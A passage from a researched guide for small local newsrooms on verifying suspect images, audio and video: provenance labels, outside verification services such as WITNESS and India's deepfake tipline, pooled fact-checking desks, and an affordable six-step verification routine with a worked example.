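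The remedy protects only the published copy. The original file and its record stay in the newsroom's email and archive, where a hacker might get them or a court might order the newsroom to hand them over. Someone might also recognise a source from the camera angle.

### Do labels make readers trust a newsroom more?

In the largest experiment so far, detailed provenance labels raised trust in news brands by up to half a point on a seven-point scale. For *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news article previews to 6,114 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway in October and November 2024.

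Each participant saw six previews, each with a headline, an introduction and a picture. Three came from a highly trusted source in their country, such as the BBC, and three from a less trusted one, such as The Sun. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no label; a Content Credentials logo; a label with details such as the picture's source, date and place; or a full label that also described the checks and edits. Participants then rated how clear the information about the pictures was, how credible the pictures were, and how much they trusted the source.

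| Label | Clarity about the picture | Credibility of the pictures | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source details | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full details | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

These figures are differences in points from the average trust in previews without a label, which was 3.91. The full label raised trust to about 4.4. A logo alone did little, and it made no difference to trust in the American sources. Less trusted sources gained slightly more, by about 0.05 of a point for each extra level of detail.

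The labels do affect trust, but only slightly compared with everything else that shapes it. They explained about 2% of the variation among the ratings each person gave to different sources. People rated the less trusted sources about a point lower than the highly trusted ones, twice the effect of the full label.

The experiment can't separate the effect of a signed record from that of telling readers who took a picture, when and where, because no group saw those details in an ordinary caption without the Content Credentials branding. The logo had very little effect, which suggests that the details matter more. A local paper could already print them under its pictures without buying a certificate.

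The experiment measured trust, not whether people could tell real pictures from fakes. It included no AI-generated images, most of the articles covered finance and economics, and the researchers themselves filled in some of the details on the labels. Participants saw the labels directly under the pictures in a survey, but someone scrolling through the news may never notice them. All six sources were national, and readers may judge a local paper differently if they know its reporter in person.

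Trattner and colleagues cite a less encouraging 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues, which tested provenance labels on social media. The labels helped people recognise manipulative content, but they also lowered trust in credible sources. The two results may not conflict, because a label on a news site describes that site's own picture, while a social media feed mixes honest and dishonest posts. But they suggest an editor shouldn't assume a label will help everywhere the picture appears.

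In one of the BBC's own studies, a label increased trust among 83% of participants, but the BBC studied only its own brand and the work was not peer reviewed. The BBC also found larger gains among people who didn't use BBC News, whereas Trattner and colleagues found that labels improved opinions of pictures slightly more among a source's regular users. It's therefore unclear whether labels would help a local paper more with its regular readers or with people who don't read it.

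### Should a local newsroom wait?

The best argument for waiting is that the technology still changes too fast for a newsroom with no technical staff. A CBC story signed with an older certificate no longer validates, according to IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers*. All four signed pictures from IPTC's own website failed validation in Metawatch's November run, according to IPTC (2026), which gives no cause. IPTC teaches publishers to sign, and if it can't always keep its own signatures valid, a two-person newsroom will struggle to do so. A failed signature could also make a genuine picture look suspicious.

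The tools may also need to change again. At the Toronto summit, the chair of IPTC's provenance committee presented a draft statement from the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries. It called for every tool to support the publisher's signature alongside C2PA's own, the trade site Kaptur reports. Most of the products on IPTC's July list didn't have that built in, so a newsroom that buys one now may have to pay for more integration work later. And most of the audience won't receive the signature until platforms keep the records, which California will require large platforms to do from January 2027 where technically feasible.

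A newsroom also has a reasonable case for joining now. Camera makers and publishers have spent years waiting for each other. Schellmann and colleagues think that provenance records might help local outlets more than famous national ones, provided that audiences understand the records. They think this is especially so when a local outlet runs national or international news. A national paper's name may already reassure a stranger, but few people outside Maine know WABI. Signing early could also help the archive. IPTC keeps expired certificates on its list so that people can still check files signed while the certificates were valid, which could matter if a paper closes and its website disappears.

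Waiting seems better for most small newsrooms, because the costs start immediately and the main benefit depends on platforms and readers. A television station that forgers have already imitated has more reason to start, particularly if its owner has developers who can do the work once for all the owner's stations. Other newsrooms can ask their CMS supplier whether the system keeps C2PA records and publisher signatures, and ask again before renewing the contract.

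## Who will help a small newsroom verify a file or a claim?

Some outside organisations analyse a suspicious file when a journalist sends it in, and others share finished checks or lend their staff. A weekly newspaper that receives a strange voicemail from its mayor needs somebody to analyse the recording. For a viral clip of a Senate candidate, the newspaper may only need to find out whether a fact-checker has already debunked it.

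### Sending a file to WITNESS

WITNESS, which passed the Netanyahu café video to three expert teams, has run its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since March 2023 to connect journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers with specialists in AI-made media. In early 2024 the force had about 40 experts in 15 teams, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*.

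A newsroom applies to WITNESS through an online form. If WITNESS takes the case, it passes the file to teams that specialise in that kind of media, then explains their findings in plain language to the journalist, who can use them freely.

The service is meant for newsrooms with few resources. Its manager, shirin anlen, told GIJN that it was less likely to help The New York Times or the Guardian because they have their own investigators. That should favour a county weekly, but WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* describes the force's purpose as analysing content that could contribute to violence or affect democracy or human rights. A forged recording of a mayor in the week before an election might qualify, while a fake picture of a fire at the feed store probably wouldn't.

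The force seems to take few cases. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* gives percentages for the force's first two years but no total. Nearly all of the percentages fit a total of 36 cases. For example, 39% would be 14 cases, 22% would be eight and 14% would be five. A total of 72 would also fit. Thirty-six cases in about 25 months would be between one and two a month worldwide.

None of those cases came from the United States or Canada. Africa accounted for 30%, Asia and Europe for 28% each, and Latin America for 14%. WITNESS concentrates on places where journalists have the least access to good detection tools, and American local reporters may never have applied. The kinds of files WITNESS handles would suit them, since 64% of the cases were audio recordings, which are the hardest for a reporter to check by hand.

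The experts help most when the software fails or misleads. In 36% of the cases, the detection tools gave no reliable result. In a third, the experts also used other methods, such as reading metadata or tracing related accounts. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video used as evidence against protesters in Georgia. A detector flagged it as AI, but the experts recognised that someone had only blurred parts of the picture and drawn a red circle on it.

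The force's experts can also help when someone claims that a real recording is fake. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The experts confirmed that it was real, but anlen and Wojciak say it was hard to provide evidence, because showing that nobody has manipulated a file is harder than finding a manipulation.

However, the experts often don't know the local language or context. In 2025 they reported several times that this forced them to rely on their tools and left them unable to tell when a tool was wrong. A native Spanish speaker with training in linguistics helped confirm that a recording of Evo Morales, the former Bolivian president, was authentic. A reporter who applies should therefore explain who the speaker is and where they grew up, and attach other recordings of the same voice.

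The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's *Expression of interest* form promises journalists a "timely assessment" but sets no deadline. GIJN warned that the force's capacity was limited. WITNESS's *Reality Check* reports that the force was still expanding in September 2026, when it launched its first regional version, in Brazil, the month before that country's elections. WITNESS is a non-profit that depends on funders. Its executive director, Sam Gregory, stepped down in October, and a former board member is filling in.

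### A video of Haifa port

In March 2026, journalists at the news agency AFP asked WITNESS for help with a video that seemed to show a bomb exploding at the port of Haifa in Israel. WITNESS passed the video to Recod.ai, an artificial intelligence laboratory at the State University of Campinas in Brazil. Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026) describes what the laboratory did.

Mateus de Padua Vicente, a doctoral student, analysed the video with several tools. The software could handle only still images, so he had to work frame by frame. At 30 frames a second, even a ten-second clip has 300 frames.

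One program, which looks for inconsistencies among pixels, flagged the smoke. The trail was too smooth, with no texture, and its lighting didn't seem to match the position of the sun. The background buildings were blurred, and the picture blurred at the moment of the explosion. Vicente reported that the video was probably fake and identified the frames most likely to be artificial.

This was more useful to AFP than a bare percentage, because its journalists could look at the same frames and judge the reasons themselves. But several of the clues are weak, since compression or a phone camera losing focus could also have caused them. A witness at the port, or a second video from another angle, would have been better evidence. Pesquisa FAPESP doesn't report how long the analysis took, so we can't tell whether a newsroom on deadline could have waited for it.

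AFP is one of the world's largest news agencies and helps develop the Verification Plugin. If its specialists needed help from a laboratory in Brazil, a reporter at a weekly needn't be embarrassed to ask for help.

Recod.ai received 20 suspicious videos in 2025 and about ten in the first few months of 2026. It has helped the Brazilian news website G1 and the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa. Demand is growing. Lupa found that AI-generated falsehoods rose by 308% between 2024 and 2025 and made up a quarter of its checks.

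The laboratory also benefits from these cases, which Vicente calls a "living laboratory" because they expose weaknesses that academic datasets don't. FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation that publishes the magazine, funds the laboratory's work on synthetic images. This kind of help may be free for a newsroom, but it can end when a grant runs out or a student graduates.

An editor elsewhere could look for a similar arrangement nearby. GIJN suggests approaching university forensic laboratories and IT departments, and keeping a list of experts whom other outlets have quoted on AI fakes. Some help doesn't require a laboratory. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, once played a supposed recording of Joe Biden to several native speakers of American English, who noticed at once that the speaker mispronounced "patriot".

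News agencies are a less obvious source of help. Their verification desks mainly check what the agency itself will publish, so subscribers receive pictures that the desk has already examined. A subscribing editor can at least ask whether the desk has looked at a particular clip, since answering takes the agency far less time than a new check.

### India's public tipline

Anyone in India can send a recording to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit over WhatsApp, so a reporter at a small paper doesn't need to apply or join an organization. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and publishers, started the unit in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the national election. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, launched the WhatsApp helpline with the alliance (Meta, *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline*, 2024).

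*Year of elections* (Raina, 2024), by the unit's head, describes how the unit checks a file. A bot receives the audio or video, and staff review it. If they suspect AI, they run it through several detectors. If at least three indicate AI manipulation, the unit sends the file to outside forensic experts. The unit then writes a report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the person who submitted the file.

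Requiring three tools to agree saves the experts' time, but some fakes may never reach them. Suppose the unit runs five tools, each of which flags 60% of fakes and 13% of real recordings, and the tools make their mistakes independently. At least three tools would then flag about 2% of the real recordings, but only 68% of the fakes. These rates are invented, and real tools often share mistakes, which would change both results.

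The unit received hundreds of different files in its first months. Its bot offers short lessons on spotting fakes in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, and 12 partner media organisations help with translation and with rumours in their regions. The unit does not accept still images, and it leaves those partners to check claims, such as whether a caption is true.

Using a service like this is risky for a reporter with an exclusive, because the unit publishes its reports. A rival could learn about a leaked recording from the unit's website before the newsroom has finished its own story.

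The unit still seems to be working, since Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) described it in the present tense in March 2026. Tattle, an Indian group that builds tools against misinformation, was preparing the unit's records for public release. If they are released, researchers may be able to work out how long the unit takes to answer, which neither the unit nor WITNESS seems to have published.

### PolitiFact's local partners

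PolitiFact lends local newsrooms its reporters and its name. For the 2026 midterm elections it worked with newsrooms in nine states to rate politicians' statements, mostly in races for governor and the Senate. Sanders (2026), in *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*, lists 17 news organisations:

| Type of partner | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Television stations | 10 | WMTW in Maine, WRAL in Raleigh |
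| Metropolitan newspapers | 5 | Houston Chronicle, Buffalo News |
| Public radio stations | 1 | WLRN in South Florida |
| Student newspapers | 1 | The Daily Iowan |

The list includes no weekly papers or volunteer radio stations. Hearst owns eight of the 17 newsrooms: the stations in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Ohio and Iowa, and all three papers in Texas. This makes sense for PolitiFact, because one agreement with a large company can bring in several newsrooms, each reaching many more voters than a weekly does.

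PolitiFact says the partners reach about 15 million television households and nearly 40 million people, citing estimates from the ratings company Nielsen. Those figures are the partners' potential audience, not the number of people who saw a fact-check. PolitiFact doesn't estimate how many errors its partners avoided.

A partnership with a fact-checker can miss the newsroom that needs help, as happened with the forged newscasts of late October. PolitiFact's partner in Ohio was a station in Cincinnati, but the forgers imitated one in Cleveland. In Maine its partner was WMTW, but the forgers imitated WABI. PolitiFact was covering the Senate races of the candidates in both fakes, but it was Lead Stories that contacted WABI and published checks of both clips, though it had no announced partnership with either imitated station.

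The Iowa partnership is the most promising for small newsrooms. It includes the Daily Iowan, a student paper, and the University of Iowa's journalism school, which has students and teachers to do the work. The paper's publisher bought two nearby weeklies in 2024, so checks made at the university could in principle reach small-town readers. PolitiFact invites other outlets to ask about joining, and in August it was looking for partners in Michigan and Georgia.

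PolitiFact would mainly help a small newsroom with claims. Its Truth-O-Meter rates the accuracy of statements, such as what a candidate for governor said about taxes. An editor who needs to know whether a recording of the county sheriff is genuine can't get that from a Truth-O-Meter rating.

### A shared newsletter

In August 2026 five fact-checking organisations started a free weekly newsletter about the midterms. Duke lists them in *Fact Checking Midterms* as FactCheck.org, Lead Stories, PolitiFact, AFP and Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States. The Associated Press also checks viral claims but was not one of the founders.

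Duke calls it the first joint campaign of its kind among American fact-checkers. Such projects are common at election time in France, Brazil and Nigeria, but he says they have been rare in the more competitive American market. Any newsroom can subscribe, even a volunteer radio station with no budget. The checks cover AI-generated images and videos as well as false statements.

A weekly newsletter is too slow for breaking news. Lead Stories published its check of the Cleveland clip on 28 October. If the newsletter had gone out just before that, the next issue would have arrived on 4 November, the day after the election. A reporter who already has a suspicious clip should search the fact-checkers' websites instead. The newsletter is more useful for learning which fakes are going around before one reaches the newsroom.

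Factchequeado may help some of the smallest outlets more than the other four do, because many local Spanish-language papers and stations are small and few other American networks check claims in Spanish. The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for fact-checkers, gave it an award for its partnership with Spanish-language media across the country.

### Rivals who share a phone number

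Before the French presidential election of 2017, First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists in verification, ran CrossCheck, a project in which more than 30 organisations investigated rumours together. They included regional papers such as Ouest-France and La Voix du Nord. Each published check carried the logos of the outlets that endorsed it. A regional paper could therefore take part in checks that it lacked the staff to do alone.

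Brazil's Comprova used a similar model from 2018. Its 24 media organisations all published the same WhatsApp number and shared the results, GIJN reports. A rumour sent to that number reached every partner at once. If five readers had sent the same rumour to five separate tiplines, each newsroom might have ignored its single copy. With a shared number, the partners would have seen all five copies and known that the rumour was spreading.

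In India, fact-checkers and publishers formed the Shakti collective for the 2024 election, with support from Google. According to GIJN, it aimed to detect false claims earlier and to spread fact-checks in regional languages. Translation especially helps small outlets, because a fact-check available only in English or Hindi may be of little use to a paper whose readers speak Telugu.

The European Union funds a more permanent source of help, the European Digital Media Observatory, which coordinates national and regional hubs of fact-checkers and universities. The hub for Germany and Austria started in 2022 with the news agencies dpa, AFP and APA, the non-profit newsroom Correctiv and the Technical University of Dortmund among its members. A local German paper can look up their checks in its own language. But national agencies will mostly choose national claims, so they are unlikely to check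 a rumour about a town's swimming pool.

There seems to be no good measurement of how many errors any of these projects prevented. Checks and website visits are easy to count, but to count avoided errors, researchers would need to know what the partners would have published without the project.

### What does pooling save?

A joint verification desk could save small newsrooms far more time than sharing finished checks would. Some invented figures show why.

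Suppose 20 weeklies each spend 40 hours a year on training and tools, and each checks ten files at three hours apiece. Together they spend

20 × (40 + 10 × 3) = 1,400 hours

Suppose three of each paper's ten files are statewide fakes that all 20 papers receive. If the papers share finished checks, they examine those three files once instead of 20 times. That removes 57 checks and saves 171 hours, or 12%. If every file is purely local, sharing saves no time because no other paper has checked the same file.

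A joint desk with one trained specialist would need

40 + 200 × 3 = 640 hours

even if no two papers ever received the same file. This saves 54%, all of it from training one person instead of 20. The true saving would be smaller, since a specialist 100 miles away can't knock on doors. If a local reporter spent an extra hour helping with each file, it would fall to 40%.

Newsrooms still have good reason to pool verification work when fakes are local, but different work is worth sharing. Most existing networks share finished fact-checks about national politics, which are the easiest to distribute but help least with a file that only one town has seen.

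The desk in this example would need about a third of a full-time position. It would be closed most of the time, because covering every hour of the week takes more than four full-time people. Twenty weeklies that mostly publish on Thursdays could work with those limited hours, but a television station that receives a clip at 9 p.m. could not.

### Why a busy desk is slow

Queues make the problem worse. If files arrive at random and the checks vary in length, a simple formula gives the average time from submission to answer at a desk with one specialist:

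1 / (c − a)

where c is the number of files that the specialist can check in a week and a is the number that arrive. If the specialist can check five files a week and three arrive, the average is half a week. At four arrivals it is a week, and at four and a half it is two weeks.

If the desk is busy 90% of the time, which might please a funder, each newsroom waits a fortnight. A fast service needs staff who are idle for part of the week, which is hard to justify in a grant application. Big news also brings requests from every newsroom at once. During a war or in the last week of an election, more files can arrive than the experts can check, and the backlog grows until the rush is over.

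Experts who can verify files are scarce, so they usually take the most important cases first. WITNESS, for example, asks for high-impact cases. This is a fair way to ration experts' time, but a weekly newspaper's doubtful recording of a school board member will nearly always have to wait behind one of a president.

### After Meta stopped paying

The organisations that produce finished checks have lost an important customer, Meta. From 2016 it paid independent fact-checkers to examine posts on Facebook, and later on Instagram, but it ended the programme in the United States in 2025. Digiday describes this as part of technology companies' wider retreat from fact-checking. AFP, FactCheck.org, Lead Stories and PolitiFact, four of the five organisations behind the midterm newsletter, had taken part in the programme.

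The newsletter is partly a response to political polarisation and AI-generated falsehoods, which Duke says are pushing the fact-checkers to combine their efforts. He doesn't mention Meta's funding, but organisations with less income also have a reason to share an audience.

Local newsrooms also lost a warning system when Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and rate. Under the old programme, a reporter who found a debunked clip in a town's Facebook group could see a label on it with a link to the fact-check. Schellmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that Community Notes can slow the spread of a post and make its author more likely to delete it, but warn that trolls can use them to "verify" something misleading.

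Notes are probably least useful for local fakes. A note appears only after enough users have rated it helpful, and a note on a false picture in a group of 900 people may never get enough ratings. The old programme had a similar weakness, since national fact-checkers seldom looked at rumours from one town.

### A wire service for verification?

Schellmann and colleagues argue that newsrooms need shared verification infrastructure, comparable to the wire services that once let newspapers pool their reporting. They observe that most current remedies serve either individual journalists, such as checklists and detectors, or whole platforms, such as moderation, with little in between. They would build on Bellingcat's methods, the Global Investigative Journalism Network and the work of First Draft. They also want a clearing house that would keep testing verification tools and tell reporters which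 have changed or disappeared.

A shared verification service would in some ways resemble the Associated Press, which began in 1846 when New York newspapers agreed to share the cost of getting news from the war with Mexico. No paper could easily afford the couriers alone, and verification has a similar fixed cost. But every member could print the same war report, while a check of a file about one county's water tower interests only one member. For local files, the service would work more like insurance, with each paper paying every year for help it might need once.

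Newsrooms that rely on a shared service also risk losing it. First Draft no longer exists under that name, and its work moved to the Information Futures Lab at Brown University. When a shared service closes, members that stopped training their own staff while they relied on it are worse off than before they joined.

Of the objections to a shared desk, competition has the most support in Duke's account of the American market. A station with an exclusive video won't want to show it to a desk it shares with a rival across town. But competition matters least where newsrooms most need help. Medill found more than 1,500 counties with only one source of local news, and a paper without a local rival has no scoop to protect. Comprova suggests that even competitors can share rumours the public sends in, while keeping their own leaks to themselves.

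Independence is harder to guarantee. Meta helped launch the Indian tipline and Google supported Shakti, so both services depended on companies whose products spread or generate some of the material the services check. There is no evidence that either sponsor influenced a result. The more immediate danger is losing funding, as American fact-checkers did in 2025 when a company changed its policy. Membership fees would be safer, but the newsrooms that most need the service can least afford them.

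Working with a partner also ties each organization's reputation to the other's. An editor whose readers distrust national fact-checkers may not want PolitiFact's name on the front page. A forensic finding, such as evidence that someone spliced two recordings together, carries less of this risk than a verdict on a politician's honesty.

Relying on one desk can also spread a mistake. Suppose 20 papers work alone, and each has a 5% chance of accepting a particular fake. On average, one will publish it, and will have reason to look again when the other 19 don't. If all 20 rely on a joint desk with a 2% chance of error, each paper is less likely to publish the fake. But when the desk is wrong, all 20 publish it, and their agreement makes it look well confirmed.

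Three students at the University of São Paulo have built a WhatsApp assistant called *Tá Certo Isso AI?*, which answers questions from the public using only trusted sources, such as fact-checking agencies. This keeps it from repeating rumours it finds online, but it would probably present a fact-checker's error as fact, which could spread the error further.

A joint desk could reduce the danger by sending its answer with the supporting evidence, such as the earlier copy of the picture, the frames that look wrong, and the name of the person it called. An editor who knows the town could then notice if the desk had misidentified the location. Schellmann and colleagues likewise want specialist teams to publish their methods step by step, so that newsrooms with fewer resources can learn from them.

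## What verification routine can a small newsroom afford?

A newsroom of about five people can spend less than ten minutes checking most of the files it wants to publish, and a few hours on the handful that could seriously hurt someone. It doesn't need to check files it won't use.

Published guidance broadly agrees that newsrooms should combine several checks. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) treats tools as parts of a workflow that together raise confidence in a file. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a research review, describes newsroom verification as a mix of source, metadata and context, with a detector's score as only one part. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), journalists start with the source and the account that posted the file, then examine its provenance, then cross-check the details. Henk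 van Ess's guide for GIJN adds time limits of 30 seconds for breaking news and five minutes for a standard story, with a deep investigation when the stakes are high.

A small newsroom could turn this advice into six steps:

| Step | Time | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the harm | 1 minute | If an error could injure, defame or frighten people, rate the file high-harm | Judgement |
| Look for the source and earlier copies | 5 minutes | Stop if the caption is false | Experiments with the public |
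| Ask for the original | 2 minutes, then carry on | Silence is not evidence of a fake | Judgement, plus tests showing that detectors do worse on compressed files |
| Run watermark and detector checks | 3 minutes | A warning means more checks, and a clean result settles nothing | Tests of detectors |
| Escalate | Until the deadline | Find a confirmation that the sender didn't supply | Judgement and past cases |
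| Decide | 5 minutes | Publish, publish with stated doubts, or hold | Judgement |

An ordinary low-harm file, such as a reader's picture of snow on the high street, needs only the first three steps, which take about eight minutes, before the editor decides.

### Why start with harm and the source?

An editor needs stronger evidence for some files than for others. Let p be the chance that a file is false, H the harm of publishing it if it is false, and D the harm of holding it back if it is true. Publishing does less harm on average when

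p < D / (D + H)

If publishing a fake would do as much harm as a delay, the editor can publish when the chance of a fake is below 50%. If it would do 99 times as much harm, as it might with a recording that could end a school principal's career, the chance has to be below 1%. Nobody can measure these numbers on deadline, but the formula shows why the recording needs stronger evidence than the snow picture.

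Journalists seem to work this way already. University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes a role-playing exercise in which 24 American journalists had to decide how to verify videos in invented breaking news. They were more thorough with videos of high social or political impact. They contacted established sources first and tended to use the deepfake detector after running into obstacles such as lack of time. This doesn't show whether working this way makes them more accurate.

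The evidence is better for looking outside the file before studying its details. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* compared several kinds of lesson in an online experiment with 1,336 people. Those who learned to consult outside sources, for example with a reverse image search, trusted true news more and false news less, while those who learned to look for odd features in the content itself became more sceptical of both. The lessons taught the public to judge news stories, so the effect on reporters who check raw video could be different. Still, the result is a reason to skip van Ess's 30-second check, which relies mostly on whether a picture feels wrong, and go straight to the five-minute search.

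*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that people who searched online to check misinformation could end up believing it more. A reporter should therefore count a search result only if it leads to an earlier copy or to someone who was there, and should treat reposts of the same clip as one source.

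### When to publish, and who decides

The editor can use one rule for each outcome:

- Publish when someone independent of the sender has confirmed the event, and the place and time fit the file. For a low-harm file, sensible answers from the sender and a clean search are enough.
- Publish with stated doubts when the newsroom has confirmed the event but not some detail, and nobody would be hurt if that detail were wrong. The caption should name the detail.
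- Hold everything else, and write down what would change the decision.

The New York Times published a photograph of Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs that Donald Trump had posted, and told readers it couldn't fully verify the picture. Trusting News' *In AI age, explain how you verify visuals* describes how Meaghan Looram, the paper's director of photography, disclosed this and explained the decision to publish. A picture that a president posts is news even if it turns out to be fake. A local editor could publish a picture from the sheriff's official account for a similar reason, provided the caption identifies the source.

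This reasoning doesn't extend to an anonymous recording that accuses a teacher of racism. A caption expressing doubt would do little to protect the teacher. Kamali and colleagues cite research showing that even one exposure to a false claim makes it seem more accurate, and that people often remain influenced by misinformation after they accept a correction.

When only one editor is on duty, she can hold any file or publish a low-harm one on her own authority. Before publishing a high-harm file, she should phone a colleague and describe the evidence before giving her own opinion. If nobody answers, she should hold the file. The exception is an official safety warning, which she should publish as soon as she confirms that it came from the agency.

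These staffing rules are based on judgement and slow the work somewhat, but they give a tired person at the end of a shift a reason to stop.

### A dam video at 9 p.m.

In this invented example, an editor working alone receives a 40-second video by email. It shows brown water crashing down beside a concrete wall, and the sender writes that the dam above the town is failing.

| Time | What the editor does | What she learns |
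|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Saves the file and rates it high-harm | Either a false alarm or a late one could get people killed |
| 9:01 | Calls the county's emergency dispatcher and forwards the video | The dispatcher has had no other reports and sends a deputy |
| 9:04 | Calls the dam operator's night number | An engineer will check the gauges and call back |
| 9:07 | Calls the sender | The sender filmed from the road bridge at about 8:50 and agrees to upload the original |
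| 9:10 | Searches for stills from the video and compares them with the newsroom's own pictures of the dam | She finds no earlier copies, and the gates and railings match |
| 9:15 | Calls a reporter who lives nearby | The reporter drives to a public viewpoint well above the river |
| 9:18 | Opens the original and runs the watermark and detector checks | The file's clock says 8:52, and neither check finds anything |
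| 9:22 | Takes the engineer's call | Water is running over the spillway, as the designers intended, and the gauges look normal |
| 9:26 | Calls the dispatcher again | The deputy sees no damage, and the county has not ordered an evacuation |
| 9:29 | Reads her draft to the reporter | The reporter can see the same flow of water and agrees with the wording |
| 9:32 | Publishes the story and the video | |

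The video was authentic, but the message was wrong. The story reports that water is flowing over the spillway, that the operator and a deputy have found no damage, and that there is no evacuation order. The deputy's own look at the dam matters because the operator has an obvious reason to play down a problem.

The editor called the dispatcher before checking anything because the call took three minutes and people downstream might have been in danger. If the county had ordered an evacuation at 9:05, she would have published the order immediately and checked the video later. If no official had given her an answer by 9:30, she would have held the video and kept calling while the reporter watched from the viewpoint.

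Suppose instead that the sender doesn't answer the phone at 9:07. The editor leaves a message and moves on. She can still confirm the overflow by 9:26 and publish on time with the reporter's photograph. She holds the video because she has no account from the person who filmed it and no permission to use it. If the clip is already spreading widely on Facebook, she can describe it in the story and note that the newsroom hasn't reached the person who filmed it.

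Suppose the sender does answer, but the detector reports 85% AI. The editor has to adjust the score for how common fakes are. If 4% of the files the newsroom receives are fake, the chance that this one is fake drops to about 19%. But dramatic videos from strangers may be fake much more often than the average file. If 30% of them are, the chance is about 71%. The editor doesn't know which rate applies, so she can't base her decision on the score.

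The score is still a reason to check the video further. The engineer has confirmed the overflow but not the video, and someone could have generated a fake of a real event. She asks the sender for other clips from the same few minutes, and asks the reporter whether the view from the bridge matches. Darkness, spray and compression could all have skewed the detector's score. If everything else fits, she publishes the video and records the score in the newsroom's log. If she still has doubts, she uses the reporter's photograph. Either way, she doesn't tell readers that the video is fake, because a detector's score isn't enough evidence.

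If the score is 85% and the sender can't be reached either, she holds the video and runs the story without it.

### What to prepare before a file arrives

The editor in the example could call the engineer at 9:04 because somebody had already found his night number. A contact sheet should list night numbers for the police, fire service, schools, utilities and election office, along with the WITNESS application form and a university laboratory that might help. RSF advises media organisations to compile contacts and reporting procedures for Meta, Google, TikTok and X before a crisis. Someone should try every number once, since some may be office lines that go to voicemail after 5 p.m.

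A newsroom can do part of the checking with a submission form that asks who filmed the event, where and when, and whether anyone has edited the file. The form should also request the original, a phone number and permission to publish, and warn senders that the file may contain their location.

The log can be a shared spreadsheet with a row for each file that records who sent it, what the newsroom checked, what it found and who made the decision. The *Newsroom verification checklist* (2025) from ATC, a technology company, also recommends a documented workflow and a clear audit trail. When an old clip comes back a year later, a reporter should look it up in the log rather than rely on memory. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged deepfake videos again after feedback on each one. They did better the second time, but still made many errors, changed some of their answers and were often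 confident when wrong.

A written AI policy should say which AI tools staff may use and for what, and forbid uploading confidential recordings to a detector without the editor's approval. Trusting News' *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences* links to a free worksheet, in English and Spanish, for writing such a policy. A newsroom can start with the worksheet but will still need the kind of discussion that Isthmus had with its staff in Madison.

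The plan for responding to a forged newscast or article can fit on one page. It should list who checks what the outlet really published, who writes the denial, and where the denial will appear. RSF also recommends training legal departments in the laws on fraud, identity theft and defamation. A five-person newsroom has no legal department, so its contact sheet needs the number of a media lawyer or a press association. YouTube offers journalists a service that looks for deepfakes of them, which may be worth setting up for a well-known anchor. RSF also advises outlets to authenticate everything they publish with metadata or invisible watermarks, but this is harder to do and can wait in most small newsrooms.

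### What it costs

The cash cost can be close to zero. The Verification Plugin, OpenAI's checker and the image tool Forensically are free, and Hiya's voice detector for the Chrome browser allows 20 free uses a month, according to van Ess. But his guide also lists TrueMedia, which has closed, so someone should open every tool on the newsroom's list a few times a year.

Most of the cost is staff time. These estimates are invented, but an editor can replace them with figures from the log:

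| Task | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|
| Two 90-minute training sessions for five people | 15 |
| Contact sheet | 4 |
| Submission form and shared folder | 2 |
| AI policy | 6 |
| Plan for answering a forgery | 3 |
| Testing the tools every three months | 4 |
| 200 short checks of eight minutes | 27 |
| 10 full checks of three hours | 30 |
| **Total** | **91** |

That is 1.75 hours a week for the whole newsroom, or about 1% of the 9,000 hours five full-time people might work in a year. At $30 an hour, also an invented figure, the time costs about $2,700 a year.

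### Does training make people more accurate?

Short training can help people judge pictures, but the best recent evidence comes from intelligence analysts, not journalists. Kamali and colleagues showed 32 US government analysts 40 pictures each, gave them a 30-minute lesson on the signs of AI generation, then showed them another 40. The analysts could take as long as they wanted on each picture. They did better after the lesson, and the gain can't simply be due to an easier second set, because half of them saw the two sets in the opposite order.

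Accuracy rose by nine percentage points, from 72%. With so few analysts, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 15 points. About three quarters of the gain came from judging real pictures more accurately, which the analysts had often mistaken for fakes. Accuracy on AI pictures improved by only about four points, which could have been chance. After earlier training with faces, by contrast, people caught more fakes but also rejected more real pictures.

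The benefit for a newsroom is probably smaller than nine points, because readers mostly send pictures of scenes and the clear gain was in portraits. Accuracy on portraits rose by about 40 points, while the results for full-length pictures and groups were too uncertain to show any benefit. Kamali and colleagues also tested the analysts immediately after the lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later, and newer image generators make fewer of the mistakes that the lesson covered. Analysts with no forensic experience seemed to gain the most, which is encouraging for local reporters.

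A printed list of flaws seems much less useful. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a text-only checklist of visual signs, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement. The six-step routine instead lists things to do, such as calling the sender. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a list makes journalists more accurate at judging doubtful files.

Brief training can help journalists with other kinds of checking. For *Improving scientific accuracy in journalism*, Berger and colleagues made a video of about seven minutes on how to assess scientific studies. In their experiment with 260 German journalists, those who watched it wrote correct headlines for 64% of stories, compared with 36% for those who didn't.

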